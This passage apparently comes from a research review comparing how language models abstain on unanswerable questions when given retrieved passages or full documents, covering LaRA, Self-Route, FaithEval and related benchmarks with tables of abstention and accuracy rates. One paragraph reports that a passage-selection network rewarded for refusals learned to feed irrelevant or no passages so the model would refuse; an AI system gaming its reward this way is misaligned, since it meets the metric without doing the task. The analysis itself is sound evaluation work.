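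Each increase in the number of retrieved passages, up to 25, made the models better at location questions and worse at unanswerable ones. A model given only one passage usually lacks the information it needs to answer, so it declines, which happens to be correct when the question is unanswerable.

The last two rows are more surprising, because the closed models did better on both kinds of question with the full text than with 50 passages (about a quarter of the text). Perhaps 50 passages chosen for similarity to the question include most of the near-misses but little of the surrounding text that would show they are irrelevant. The four closed models differ a lot from one another, so I don't put much weight on the 6-point rise in abstention, but it is a reason to doubt that more text always means fewer abstentions.

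Neither this rerun nor a later one described below includes a model released after July 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### The cost on answerable questions

Retrieval's advantage on unanswerable questions has to be weighed against its weaker results on other questions. The table shows full text's average lead over retrieval across LaRA's eleven models, in percentage points. A negative number means retrieval was ahead.

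| Question type | 32k | 128k |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.1 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning | 4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparison | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| Unanswerable | −10.4 | −22.4 |

Retrieval reduces accuracy most on comparison questions. Li and colleagues found that the questions behind these failures often describe one side of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other, so the search finds only half of what the model needs. Other questions describe the comparison so abstractly that few passages resemble them. The loss is largest for some of the strongest models. In the 32k set, GPT-4o answered 79.7% of the comparison questions correctly with full text and 46.6% with retrieval.

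One of LaRA's main findings is that full text beats retrieval overall by 2.4 points in the 32k set, while retrieval beats full text by 3.7 points in the 128k set. The overall score gives equal weight to four question types, one of which is unanswerable questions. On the three answerable types alone, full text is still ahead in the 128k set by an average of 2.6 points, so the reversal comes entirely from the unanswerable questions.

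If the three answerable types are equally common, retrieval scores higher than full text on average in the 128k set only when more than about 10% of questions are unanswerable. The threshold is 6% for Llama 3.3 70B, 54% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few people have mostly unanswerable questions about a document, although lawyers checking contracts for a list of clauses may well.

### Better judgment, or just more declining?

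LaRA's published scores cannot show whether retrieval helps a model tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, because Li and colleagues don't report the false abstention rate, which is how often a model declines to answer an answerable question. Their judge marked each reply only true or false, so a wrong answer to an answerable question and a refusal to answer it both count as false.

The accuracy scores do limit how high the false abstention rate could be. In the 128k set, GPT-4o failed on about 20% of the answerable questions with full text and 30% with retrieval, so its false abstention rate was at most about 20% with full text and 30% with retrieval. Youden's J was therefore between 0.37 and 0.56 with full text and between 0.38 and 0.67 with retrieval. Because these ranges overlap, retrieval may have raised or lowered J.

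Even Llama 3.3 70B's large gain of 34 points is ambiguous, because the published scores fit two explanations. The model failed on about 38% of the answerable questions in both conditions. If it declined 5% of the answerable questions with full text and 23% with retrieval, the distance *d* between the two classes would be 1.5 in both conditions, under the bell-curve assumption used above for PeerQA. The model would then only have become more likely to decline. If it instead declined 15% in both conditions, *d* would have doubled from 0.9 to 1.8.

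Most of the missing data would take little work to collect. A judge could sort the existing replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It would also help to check whether the five passages were enough to answer each answerable question, and to run each model several times, varying how readily it declines to answer.

Shim and colleagues trained a small network to choose which passages a language model should see. When they rewarded it for correct replies to unanswerable questions, it learned to supply irrelevant passages or none at all, which made the model refuse. This worked for unanswerable questions but failed for all others, so they removed the unanswerable questions from training and used them only for testing.

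The network trained on location questions instead gave more encouraging results. It selects a continuous range of the search ranking, whose width depends on how similar the passages are to the question. With the closed models in the 128k set, it used about half of the text and beat full text on both location questions (90.5% to 88.0%) and unanswerable ones (65.9% to 58.4%). Declining more readily cannot by itself produce more right answers on location questions, so something else must have improved, perhaps the models' reading of the passages, their judgment about when to decline, or both.

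### Long patient histories

Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, found a gap in the same direction in a medical test. They used MedLoCoMo, a set of 100 long patient histories written as invented conversations based on real hospital records. The histories average about 35,000 tokens and 30 hospital stays each. Of the 1,000 questions they sampled, 286 were unanswerable because they were based on something the history does not support.

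The team tested four small open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received either the full history or up to 7,000 tokens selected from it. The team's "semantic retrieval" used another model to reduce each hospital stay to at most ten short facts, then searched for the facts closest to the question. Episodic retrieval searched the original conversations instead, and a hybrid method mixed the two. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

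| Model | Full, answerable | Full, unanswerable | Semantic, answerable | Semantic, unanswerable | Hybrid, answerable | Hybrid, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.1 | 12.9 | 41.6 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 25.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.0 | 17.1 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.9 | 16.8 | 53.8 | 18.5 | 65.8 | 19.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 63.3 | 12.2 | 47.8 | 26.2 | 65.4 | 30.8 |
| Average | 44.8 | 14.8 | 50.2 | 33.5 | 63.1 | 30.9 |
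| Average without Mistral | 57.4 | 14.0 | 47.7 | 23.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |

On average, semantic retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8% to 33.5% on unanswerable questions and from 44.8% to 50.2% on answerable ones, but Mistral's results distort both averages. With the full history, Mistral produced a usable reply to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and Akinrele and colleagues counted every failure as an error. Its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 62.2% with retrieval, mostly because it produced more usable replies.

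Excluding Mistral, semantic retrieval gained 10 points on unanswerable questions and lost 10 on answerable ones, as we would expect if the models had simply declined more often. The hybrid method gained 11 points on unanswerable questions and 4 on answerable ones. As with the trained network, declining more often cannot explain the gain on answerable questions.

One comparison condition casts more doubt on the idea that finding relevant text improves abstention. Akinrele and colleagues also gave the models only the latest 7,000 tokens of the history, regardless of the question. Accuracy on unanswerable questions averaged 30.7%, about the same as with the hybrid method and higher than with episodic retrieval (28.7%). Cutting most of the history without any search therefore produced nearly the whole gain in abstention, though accuracy on answerable questions was only 44.3%.

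The models reacted quite differently. Keeping only the latest text raised GLM-4's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 12.2% to 33.6% but lowered Qwen's from 16.8% to 8.7%. Semantic retrieval raised Qwen's accuracy from 27% to 37% on unanswerable questions about a single hospital stay, but lowered it from 7% to zero on those that spanned several stays. Because the results vary this much, an average over four such models doesn't predict much about how another model would react.

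The scoring is also less reliable than LaRA's. A second judge, a model trained for medical text, agreed with the main judge on 78.7% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.575, and the team did not check either judge against doctors. Qwen and Mistral have context windows of 32,000 tokens, so they could not read the longer histories in full. They may have missed some right answers as a result, but their unsupported answers are still errors, because a question that the full history does not answer remains unanswerable when part of the history is removed.

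None of these four models is close to the state of the art, and even at the best average in the table, they failed on two thirds of the unanswerable questions. The result is a reason for caution about small models that run on a hospital's own computers, but it is weaker evidence about language models in general.

### Self-Route: retrieve first, then read everything

If passages take less compute than the full text but are sometimes insufficient where the full text usually is enough, an obvious plan is to try the passages first. Zhuowan Li, Cheng Li and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, turned this into a method called Self-Route, which depends on the model's ability to abstain.

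Self-Route first gives the model the question and five retrieved passages of 300 words each, and tells it to write "unanswerable" if the passages do not contain the answer. If the model gives an answer, Self-Route accepts it. Otherwise, Self-Route gives the model the full text and accepts whatever it replies.

The team tested the method on nine datasets, including QASPER, with average text lengths from 3,600 to 150,000 words. The scores below average several measures, mostly word-overlap F1. The last two columns show the share of questions settled in the first step and the input tokens used as a share of what full text would need.

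| Model | Full text | Retrieval | Self-Route | Settled from passages | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 77% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 35.3 | 74% | 39% |

GPT-4o matched its full-text score with 39% fewer tokens. Gemini used 62% fewer tokens but scored 3.3 points lower. GPT-3.5 improved on its full-text score, probably in part because two of the datasets have texts far longer than its 16,000-token window, so its full-text input was incomplete.

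Retrieving more passages reduces the token saving. On the seven datasets with shorter texts, Self-Route with Gemini used about 39% of the full-text tokens with five passages and 54% with ten. With fifty passages it used 103%, because the passages alone were nearly as long as the document. Its score rose only from 43.3 to 45.2.

The model can make two mistakes in the first step, with very different consequences. If it declines when the passages contain the answer, Self-Route processes the full text unnecessarily but usually still gets the answer. If it answers when the passages are insufficient, Self-Route accepts the unsupported answer without using the full text.

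Gemini's results on En.MC, a set of multiple-choice questions about novels, show how much missed abstentions can lower a score. With Self-Route, Gemini answered 62% of the questions from the passages and scored 76.9%, compared with 85.6% for full text. Self-Route gives the same input as the full-text method on every question it passes on, so apart from chance variation, the whole 8.7-point loss comes from the questions Gemini answered from the passages. It scored about 14 points lower on those questions than it would have with the whole novel. GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions from the passages and scored no lower than it did with full text.

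Zhuowan Li and colleagues attribute this difference to OpenAI's models being more willing to decline. Declining too often annoys a user who sees only the final reply, but within Self-Route the extra refusals only use more compute. The best threshold for declining is therefore lower in the first step than for a final answer.

### Self-Route when the document has no answer

Self-Route works much less well when the full document doesn't contain the answer either. If the model correctly declines to answer from the retrieved passages, Self-Route gives it the full text, and it may then make up an answer. It has to decline twice to abstain. On LaRA's 128k set, GPT-4o declined 67% of the unanswerable questions when given passages and 56% when given the full text. If it behaved the same way inside Self-Route, it would decline at most 56%, and only 38% if the two decisions were independent.

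In Shim and colleagues' tests on the 128k set, Self-Route lost most of the advantage that retrieval had over full text on unanswerable questions. The closed models handled 57.5% of these questions correctly with Self-Route, 58.4% with full text and 71.6% with five retrieved passages. The open models handled 56.4% correctly with Self-Route, 49.5% with full text and 74.1% with five passages.

Self-Route also saved hardly any tokens on unanswerable questions. In the 32k set, the open models used 95% of the full-text tokens on these questions, compared with 26% on location questions. A law firm using Self-Route to look for missing clauses would get little benefit, because in a test like CUAD, where 70% of the clauses are absent, a careful model would send most questions on to the full contract.

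In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who include some of LaRA's creators, tested Self-Route with newer models on 478 LaRA questions. They graded answers from 0 to 4. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a large open model from July 2025, averaged 3.46 with full text, 3.32 with retrieval and 3.39 with Self-Route. The smaller Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode on, scored lower with Self-Route (3.10) than with retrieval alone (3.27).

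In the Self-Route examples, the model answers one question from incomplete passages and declines another that the passages answer. The first question asks why a character in a novel repeatedly thinks that her father will "kill" a boy. The passages mentioned that the boy's school had expelled him, so the model gave that as the reason and missed that he had been expelled several times before. The second question asks when darkness covered the view on April 2. The passages gave the time, five minutes before seven, but the model called the question unanswerable, so Self-Route sent the whole novel unnecessarily.

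Chen and colleagues also measured how often Self-Route chose correctly between passages and full text. They count full text as the correct choice only if it produces a better answer, and otherwise the passages, because they are cheaper. On unanswerable questions, Self-Route with Qwen3-235B chose correctly 22% of the time. They conclude that the model's "unanswerable" verdict is particularly unreliable on such questions.

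I think this blames the wrong part of the method. When the passages don't contain the answer, "unanswerable" is the correct verdict on the passages. Self-Route then has to check the full text, because five passages can't show whether the answer is in the other 97% of the document. The low figure mostly reflects the extra reading that this check requires.

Pre-Route decides before any search whether to use retrieved passages or the full text. It bases the choice on the question, the opening of the document and facts such as the document's type and length. With a small trained model making the choice, it was right on 75% of the unanswerable questions, and the average grade on them rose from 3.38 to 3.53. But the inputs also include the type of task. If that means LaRA's four categories, Pre-Route received a label that identified the unanswerable questions, which no real user could supply. The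 test needs to be rerun without the task type before anyone relies on the gain.

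## Experiments that remove, replace or add passages

LaRA varied how much of a document each model saw, so the content of the text changed along with its length. Other researchers keep the question fixed and edit the passages by deleting the evidence, replacing it with an unrelated passage, or adding an unrelated passage beside it. If a model then answers a question it previously declined, the edit caused the change, as long as the instructions stayed the same.

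### With the passage, without it, and with the wrong one

Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, tested six models on questions from four datasets. Each question came with its original passage, no passage, a random passage from another question, or the original passage followed by a random one. The passages averaged 128 to 221 words, so these experiments mostly test the effect of a text's content rather than its length.

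The table gives the percentage of SQuAD 2.0 questions that each model declined.

| Model | Answerable, original | Answerable, none | Answerable, random | Unanswerable, original | Unanswerable, none | Unanswerable, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 40 | 100 | 84 | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 41 | 99 | 53 | 56 | 99 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4 | 96 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45 | 60 | 100 | 82 | 70 | 99 |
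| Vicuna 13B | 21 | 49 | 95 | 65 | 60 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 13 | 84 | 25 | 21 | 84 |

Replacing the original passage with a random one made every model decline most questions. Adding a random passage after the original made little difference to four of the models, but Llama 2's false abstention rate rose from 45% to 68%.

Removing the passage made all six models decline more of the answerable questions, but four of them declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. The rate at which they declined unanswerable questions fell by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for Llama 2, 4.7 for Vicuna and 3.6 for Mistral.

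A related passage likely helps the model decline because it gives the model something to check the question against. For example, GPT-3.5 was asked what a manual application of mathematical steps is. It declined to answer when it had a passage on computational complexity that does not answer the question, but replied "Calculation" without the passage.

Wen and colleagues instructed models to write "Unanswerable" when they were not sure of the answer. For the test without passages, they deleted the words about using the documents. A model that was confident of an answer from memory was therefore following its instructions when it gave that answer, so its reply is hardly a mistake. Deleting those words may also account for part of the effect.

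With no passage, GPT-4o declined to answer 67% of the unanswerable questions and 40% of the answerable ones, so it could partly distinguish the two kinds from the question alone, as Asai and Choi's question-only classifier did.

Newer models do better on SQuAD 2.0 with the original passages. GPT-4o gave unsupported answers to 16.5% of the unanswerable questions in 2024. In the 2026 tests by Sekharan and colleagues, the figure was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while open models without extra training ranged from 29% to 51%. If about 7% of the "unanswerable" labels are wrong, as the hand check in 2018 suggested, the frontier models have little room to improve on this test.

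### Yes/no questions

The models also behaved oddly on BioASQ's 140 yes/no questions, which biomedical experts wrote. Without a passage, GPT-4o declined 45.7% of them and GPT-3.5 declined 36.4%, while the other four models declined 14% or fewer. With a random passage, none of the six models declined any, and they leaned towards "no".

Wen and colleagues conclude that all the models are reluctant to abstain on yes/no questions, but their prompts probably explain much of this reluctance. For BioASQ, they told the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and then to answer "Unanswerable" if unsure. Their prompt for PubmedQA, which turns the titles of biomedical papers into yes/no questions, listed "Unanswerable" as a third permitted answer. On PubmedQA, all six models declined to answer more than 90% of the time when given a random passage.

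They also removed the yes/no instruction. The table shows the percentage of yes/no questions that four models declined when given no passage, first with the instruction and then without it.

| Model | PubmedQA, with | PubmedQA, without | BioASQ, with | BioASQ, without | QASPER, with | QASPER, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 0 | 84 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 30 | 50 | 3 | 56 | 1 | 22 |
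| Vicuna 13B | 90 | 83 | 11 | 54 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 | 48 | 36 | 29 | 98 | 43 |

The rate at which a model declines to answer varies too much to be a fixed trait of the model. Flan-T5 went from never declining to declining at least 80% of the time, but GPT-3.5 declined less often on all three datasets. Changing the prompt's word for declining from "unanswerable" to "maybe" also cut Vicuna's rate on PubmedQA from 90% to 9%.

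For QASPER's unanswerable questions, the "original" passage was empty. GPT-4o declined 98.6% of them, but that doesn't show that it can read a paper and recognize that the answer is missing. The empty passages also explain why adding a random passage raised Vicuna's overall QASPER score by 4.7 points. On the unanswerable questions, the random passage became the only text, and Vicuna's abstention rate rose from 57% to 92%.

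### Sufficient and insufficient context

Joren and colleagues left the passages as the search or the dataset supplied them, and sorted the cases by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that lead to a verdict, including those about hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer each one, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. On the hand-labelled cases, the rater was 93% accurate with one worked example in the prompt and 87% accurate without it. Searching the text for the reference answer's exact words was 81% accurate, but requires knowing the answer in advance.

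The 115 hand-labelled cases give the clearest view of the models' behaviour. The figures are percentages of replies.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 5 | 13 | 23 | 62 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 54 | 37 |
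| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78 | 5 | 18 | 8 | 73 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 | 3 | 25 | 10 | 56 | 35 |

All five models declined at least half of the insufficient cases. With only 52 such cases, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 14 points. On the larger datasets, which the automatic rater labelled, Joren and colleagues found that models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined. They describe the two sets of results as consistent, but the models did noticeably better on the hand-labelled cases.

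The sufficient and insufficient cases involve different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the passages. A search is more likely to fail on an obscure question, which the model would also find harder. Comparing the same questions with and without retrieval avoids this problem. Retrieval lowered the abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

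A fall in abstention is desirable if the passages contain the answer. Gemini's 100% figure comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The passages contained enough information to answer 77% of these questions, so most of Gemini's new answers could have been correct.

The increase in wrong answers is better evidence that insufficient context can do harm. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the paper's authors, reports that Gemma answered wrongly on 10.2% of questions without any context and on 66.1% when the context was insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, which may be harder, but that can't explain the whole increase. Those questions made up at least 23% of each of the three datasets, so even if every wrong answer without context had fallen on them,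 Gemma would have been wrong on at most 45% of them. The passages must have caused some of the additional errors.

Rashtchian and Juan suggest that the presence of any contextual information makes a model more confident, so it answers when it should decline. This is too broad, since random passages made the models in the 2024 perturbation study decline far more often. Passages related to the question are a more likely cause. One of the Google examples is the question of which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that explains what a 404 error means is relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory (CERN). A model that judges whether the passage is relevant, instead of whether it is sufficient, would answer anyway.

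Retrieval reduced Mistral 7B's wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% on MuSiQue and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA, so passages don't make every model worse. Mistral 7B already answered most questions without passages, so adding them could not reduce its abstentions by much.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues' method, selective generation, combines the rater's label with the model's confidence in its answer to decide when the model should decline. They rejected the simpler rule of declining whenever the context is insufficient, because models often answer correctly anyway.

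For open models, they measure confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each is correct. This takes too many calls for commercial models, so they ask those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A smaller rater, FLAMe, labels whether the context is sufficient. It reads the context in 1,600-token pieces and calls the whole context sufficient if any piece is, so it can miss an answer that requires facts from two pieces.

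A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + k·s))

Here *c* is the model's confidence, and *s* is 1 if the rater labels the context sufficient and 0 otherwise. The regression fits *a*, *b* and *k* to examples with known outcomes. The system withholds any answer whose estimated chance of being wrong is above a threshold that the operator can adjust.

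Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. At about 70% coverage on HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by over 5 points compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10 points at the settings with the highest accuracy. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, there was no gain, and the label's regression weight was zero.

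Both methods answer the same share of questions, so the gains come from better selection of which questions to answer, not just from declining more often. But the regression predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether the text supports it. It will therefore accept correct answers that the model recalled from memory, which is acceptable for general knowledge but not for questions about a contract.

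Joren and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. The trained model declined 1% to 2% of questions, compared with 9% to 12% before training.

### Reading the search results in windows

If related but insufficient text causes errors, giving the model less of it at a time might help. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) used keyword search to rank whole Wikipedia pages and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro in windows, best matches first. If the model found the answer in a window, it gave the answer and the process stopped. Otherwise, it replied that the answer was not there and moved on to the next window. A window of 60 pages worked best.

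| Pages supplied | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 at once | 55.9 | 82.9 | 50.2 |
| Top 100 at once | 57.2 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| Top 200 at once | 56.9 | 83.1 | 51.1 |
| In windows | 57.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 |
| Average pages read in windows | 76.8 | 65.2 | 70.4 |

The scores are percentages of answers that exactly match the reference. Reading in windows was slightly more accurate than reading 100 pages at once, but the gains are too small to matter. The paper gives the saving as over 50% of tokens in one place and as about 1.5 times fewer tokens in another. On average the model read 71 pages, which is 29% fewer than 100 and 65% fewer than 200, so the 50% figure seems to fit only the comparison with 200 pages.

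The method depends on the model declining when a window lacks the answer, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in 54.3% of such windows. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing a correct refusal, did not significantly reduce this rate.

The process stops at the first answer, so these errors accumulate. If the model wrongly answers a share *u* of the windows without the answer, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting past *n* of them is

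(1 − u)ⁿ

| Windows without the answer | *u* = 54.3% | *u* = 10% | *u* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 21% | 81% | 94% |
| 3 | 10% | 73% | 91% |
| 5 | 2% | 59% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 35% | 74% |

With the best matches first, the model read fewer than 0.5 windows on average before reaching one with the right page. By this calculation, it would answer at most 27% of questions prematurely. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order, the model had to get past 3.8 windows on average. If every question required getting past three or four, the model would succeed about 5% of the time, and accuracy did fall considerably. Real errors are probably not independent. The model is prone to answer some questions prematurely in every window and others in none, so it would get through a long run of windows on more questions than the table suggests.

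If a document doesn't contain the answer, good ordering can't help, because the model has to decline to answer from every window. Suppose a program cuts the water company's 30-page report into five windows and the model wrongly answers from 10% of them. The question about 2026 would then get an unsupported answer 41% of the time. To keep that below 10%, the model could wrongly answer from no more than about 2% of windows.

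The 54.3% figure may be too high, because Wang and colleagues assumed that a window lacked the answer if it lacked the page marked as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov found that this kind of shortcut mislabels many contexts, and 60 Wikipedia pages on a closely related subject may well include the answer elsewhere.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), a small study with stricter checks, found a much lower rate. It replaced the gold evidence with five closely matching passages and confirmed that none contained a known form of the answer. Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, explicitly instructed to abstain, answered at most 3% of the time. The prompts differed and five passages are much less text than 60 pages, so mislabelled windows may not explain the whole gap.

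### Passages edited to omit the answer

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite passages from ten datasets so that they no longer supported the answer but kept most of their text. Human checkers agreed with the result more than 98% of the time, and the final set had about 2,400 questions. Models were prompted to use only the context and to answer "unknown" if it had no information.

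The table gives the abstention rates, in percent, of some of the 18 models. Ming and colleagues counted only the word "unknown" as an abstention in the strict score and also accepted similar phrases in the lenient one. The columns for single datasets use the strict score.

| Model | Strict average | Lenient average | HotpotQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 63 | 72 | 23 |
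| GPT-4o | 60 | 60 | 81 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55 | 55 | 63 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 49 | 63 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 15 | 29 | 8 |
| Phi-3-medium | 7 | 25 | 18 | 2 |

Even the best of these 2024 models gave unsupported answers to more than a third of the questions. GPT-4o abstained on 75% of the questions in the SQuAD portion, whereas in the perturbation study it declined almost every answerable SQuAD question paired with a random passage. The prompts and questions differed, but the gap is consistent with the idea that abstaining is harder when the passage is on the right subject.

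Asking for reasoning raised the best result to 71.8%. However, the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning can't have influenced the answer. The scoring accepted any reply that mentioned "unknown", and a longer reply has more chances to do so.

Ming and colleagues don't report how often the instruction to say "unknown" caused false abstentions on the unedited passages. They did find that a similar instruction, about conflicting evidence, lowered accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

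Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fill that gap with a benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They gave models each question twice, once with a sufficient passage and once with a minimally edited version that was insufficient. They tested 27 open models, 12 of them both with and without a reasoning mode. The table below shows some of the averages. Its last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give Youden's J and the bell-curve distance *d* used above for PeerQA.

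| Model | Unsupported answers | False abstentions | J | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 17% | 9% | 0.74 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28% | 6% | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 57% | 2% | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 8% | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12% | 48% | 0.39 | 1.2 |

Most of the models answered too readily. Reasoning made this worse in 10 of the 12 Qwen models tested both with and without it, though Qwen3.5 9B improved a good deal. For Qwen3.6 27B, *d* fell only slightly, so reasoning mainly made the model more willing to answer.

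The paired design also allows a score that a model can't raise just by becoming more or less cautious. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model answered a question when given the sufficient passage and declined the same question when given the insufficient one. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. Gemma 4 31B scored 70%.

Editing a passage to support a wrong answer has a different effect from removing the evidence. Setiawan replaced the correct name, date or number in a passage with a false one. The three small models answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the false detail. Setiawan counts every answer as a failure, but by Joren and colleagues' definition the passage is sufficient, because it supports a plausible answer. A model can't reasonably be expected to detect that a document is false without other evidence. If a question asks what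 the document states, the false detail is the correct answer.

### Answers from memory

A model may answer correctly from memory even when the passage doesn't contain enough information, and studies disagree about whether that is an error. Ming and colleagues count it as one because their prompt restricts the model to the context, but their test of missing evidence doesn't separate remembered answers from invented ones. Every model did badly on SearchQA, but its questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so many of the unsupported answers were probably true. Wang and colleagues don't separate remembered answers from invented ones either, although their questions come from well-known datasets based on Wikipedia.

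Which answers count as errors can change how models compare. In the cases from Joren and colleagues that were labelled by hand as having insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 50% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. The gap is about 12 points if every answer counts as an error, but 25 points if only wrong answers do, because GPT-4o was right much more often.

Joren and colleagues tried to remove the effect of memory by leaving out questions that a model had answered correctly without passages. The model still answered some of the remaining questions correctly with insufficient context, and lucky guesses on yes/no questions don't explain all of these answers. In some cases, the passage supplied one fact and the model remembered the other. For example, a passage listed the actresses in a film, and the model knew which of them had appeared in a particular television series. A test without passages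 can't detect this partial memory.

Wen and colleagues inspected a sample of the BioASQ questions that GPT-3.5 answered without a passage, and about 90% of the answers were correct. This suggests that the model was answering from memory, but it also tended to answer "yes". When the researchers reversed the meaning of some questions it had got wrong, for instance by replacing "decreased" with its opposite, it still answered "yes" every time.

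Zhang and colleagues counted how often models gave the reference answer even though the passage no longer supported it. Every model did this sometimes, and in most model families the larger models did it more often. Memory also interfered when the passage was sufficient to answer the question. Gemma 4 31B answered 85% of questions correctly when the passages stated true facts, but only 42% when they contradicted the real world.

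However, a model can answer correctly without evidence even if it hasn't memorised the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses web pages written after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised them. Without any retrieved text, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% accuracy on questions about such pages, presumably by inference and guesswork. Zhang and colleagues count every right answer as memory, so they probably overstate how much the models remembered.

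Models are much less able to answer questions about private documents from memory. If a water company never published how much pipe it replaced, no model will have learned the figure from its training data. Tests built on Wikipedia and quiz questions may therefore overstate how often a model would answer without support from a private report. However, the unsupported answers it did give about a private report would more often be wrong.

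## Experiments that lengthen the text

Most passages in the editing experiments were no longer than a few hundred words, so the results may not hold for a 30-page report. Other researchers place facts in much longer texts, up to a million tokens, and test whether models can still tell which facts are present and which are absent. The effect of length varies greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well with a million tokens as with far fewer, but the open model GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of questions about absent facts at 32,000 tokens and to 70% at 200,000.

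None of these studies reports the false abstention rate, so, as with LaRA, the scores only set limits on Youden's J. If a model declines a share *r* of the unanswerable questions and correctly answers a share *c* of the answerable ones, then

r + c − 1 ≤ J ≤ r

Changes in *r* and *c* also help to show how extra text affects a model. If the extra text only made the model answer more often, the model would give more unsupported answers but get at least as many answerable questions right. If unsupported answers increase and correct answers decrease, the model has also become worse at reading the text, at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or both.

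### Invented facts in a cycle of novels

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, which runs to about 2 million tokens. No model could have learned these facts in training. The researchers tested four models at ten text lengths, from a tenth of each model's maximum up to the maximum, and placed a paragraph of facts at ten depths in the text.

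Each prompt had 30 questions, apparently ten of each of three types. Extraction questions asked for a fact stated in the story, inference questions asked for something that follows from those facts, and the third type asked about things the story doesn't mention. GPT-5-mini, one of the models tested, also graded the answers. Its grades matched a human's on 59 of 60 answers.

Every quiz was run with two prompts. The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer if the story did not state one. The cautious prompt added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up."

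The table shows the percentage of questions handled correctly, first averaged over all ten lengths and then at the model's maximum length. The last column is the lowest value of J consistent with the scores, counting extraction and inference questions together as answerable.

| Model and maximum length | Prompt | Extraction, all / max | Inference, all / max | Absent facts declined, all / max | Lowest J, all / max |
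|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 million | standard | 98 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 87 / 86 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| | cautious | 98 / 97 | 99 / 99 | 87 / 86 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini, 272,000 | standard | 96 / 89 | 96 / 88 | 74 / 73 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
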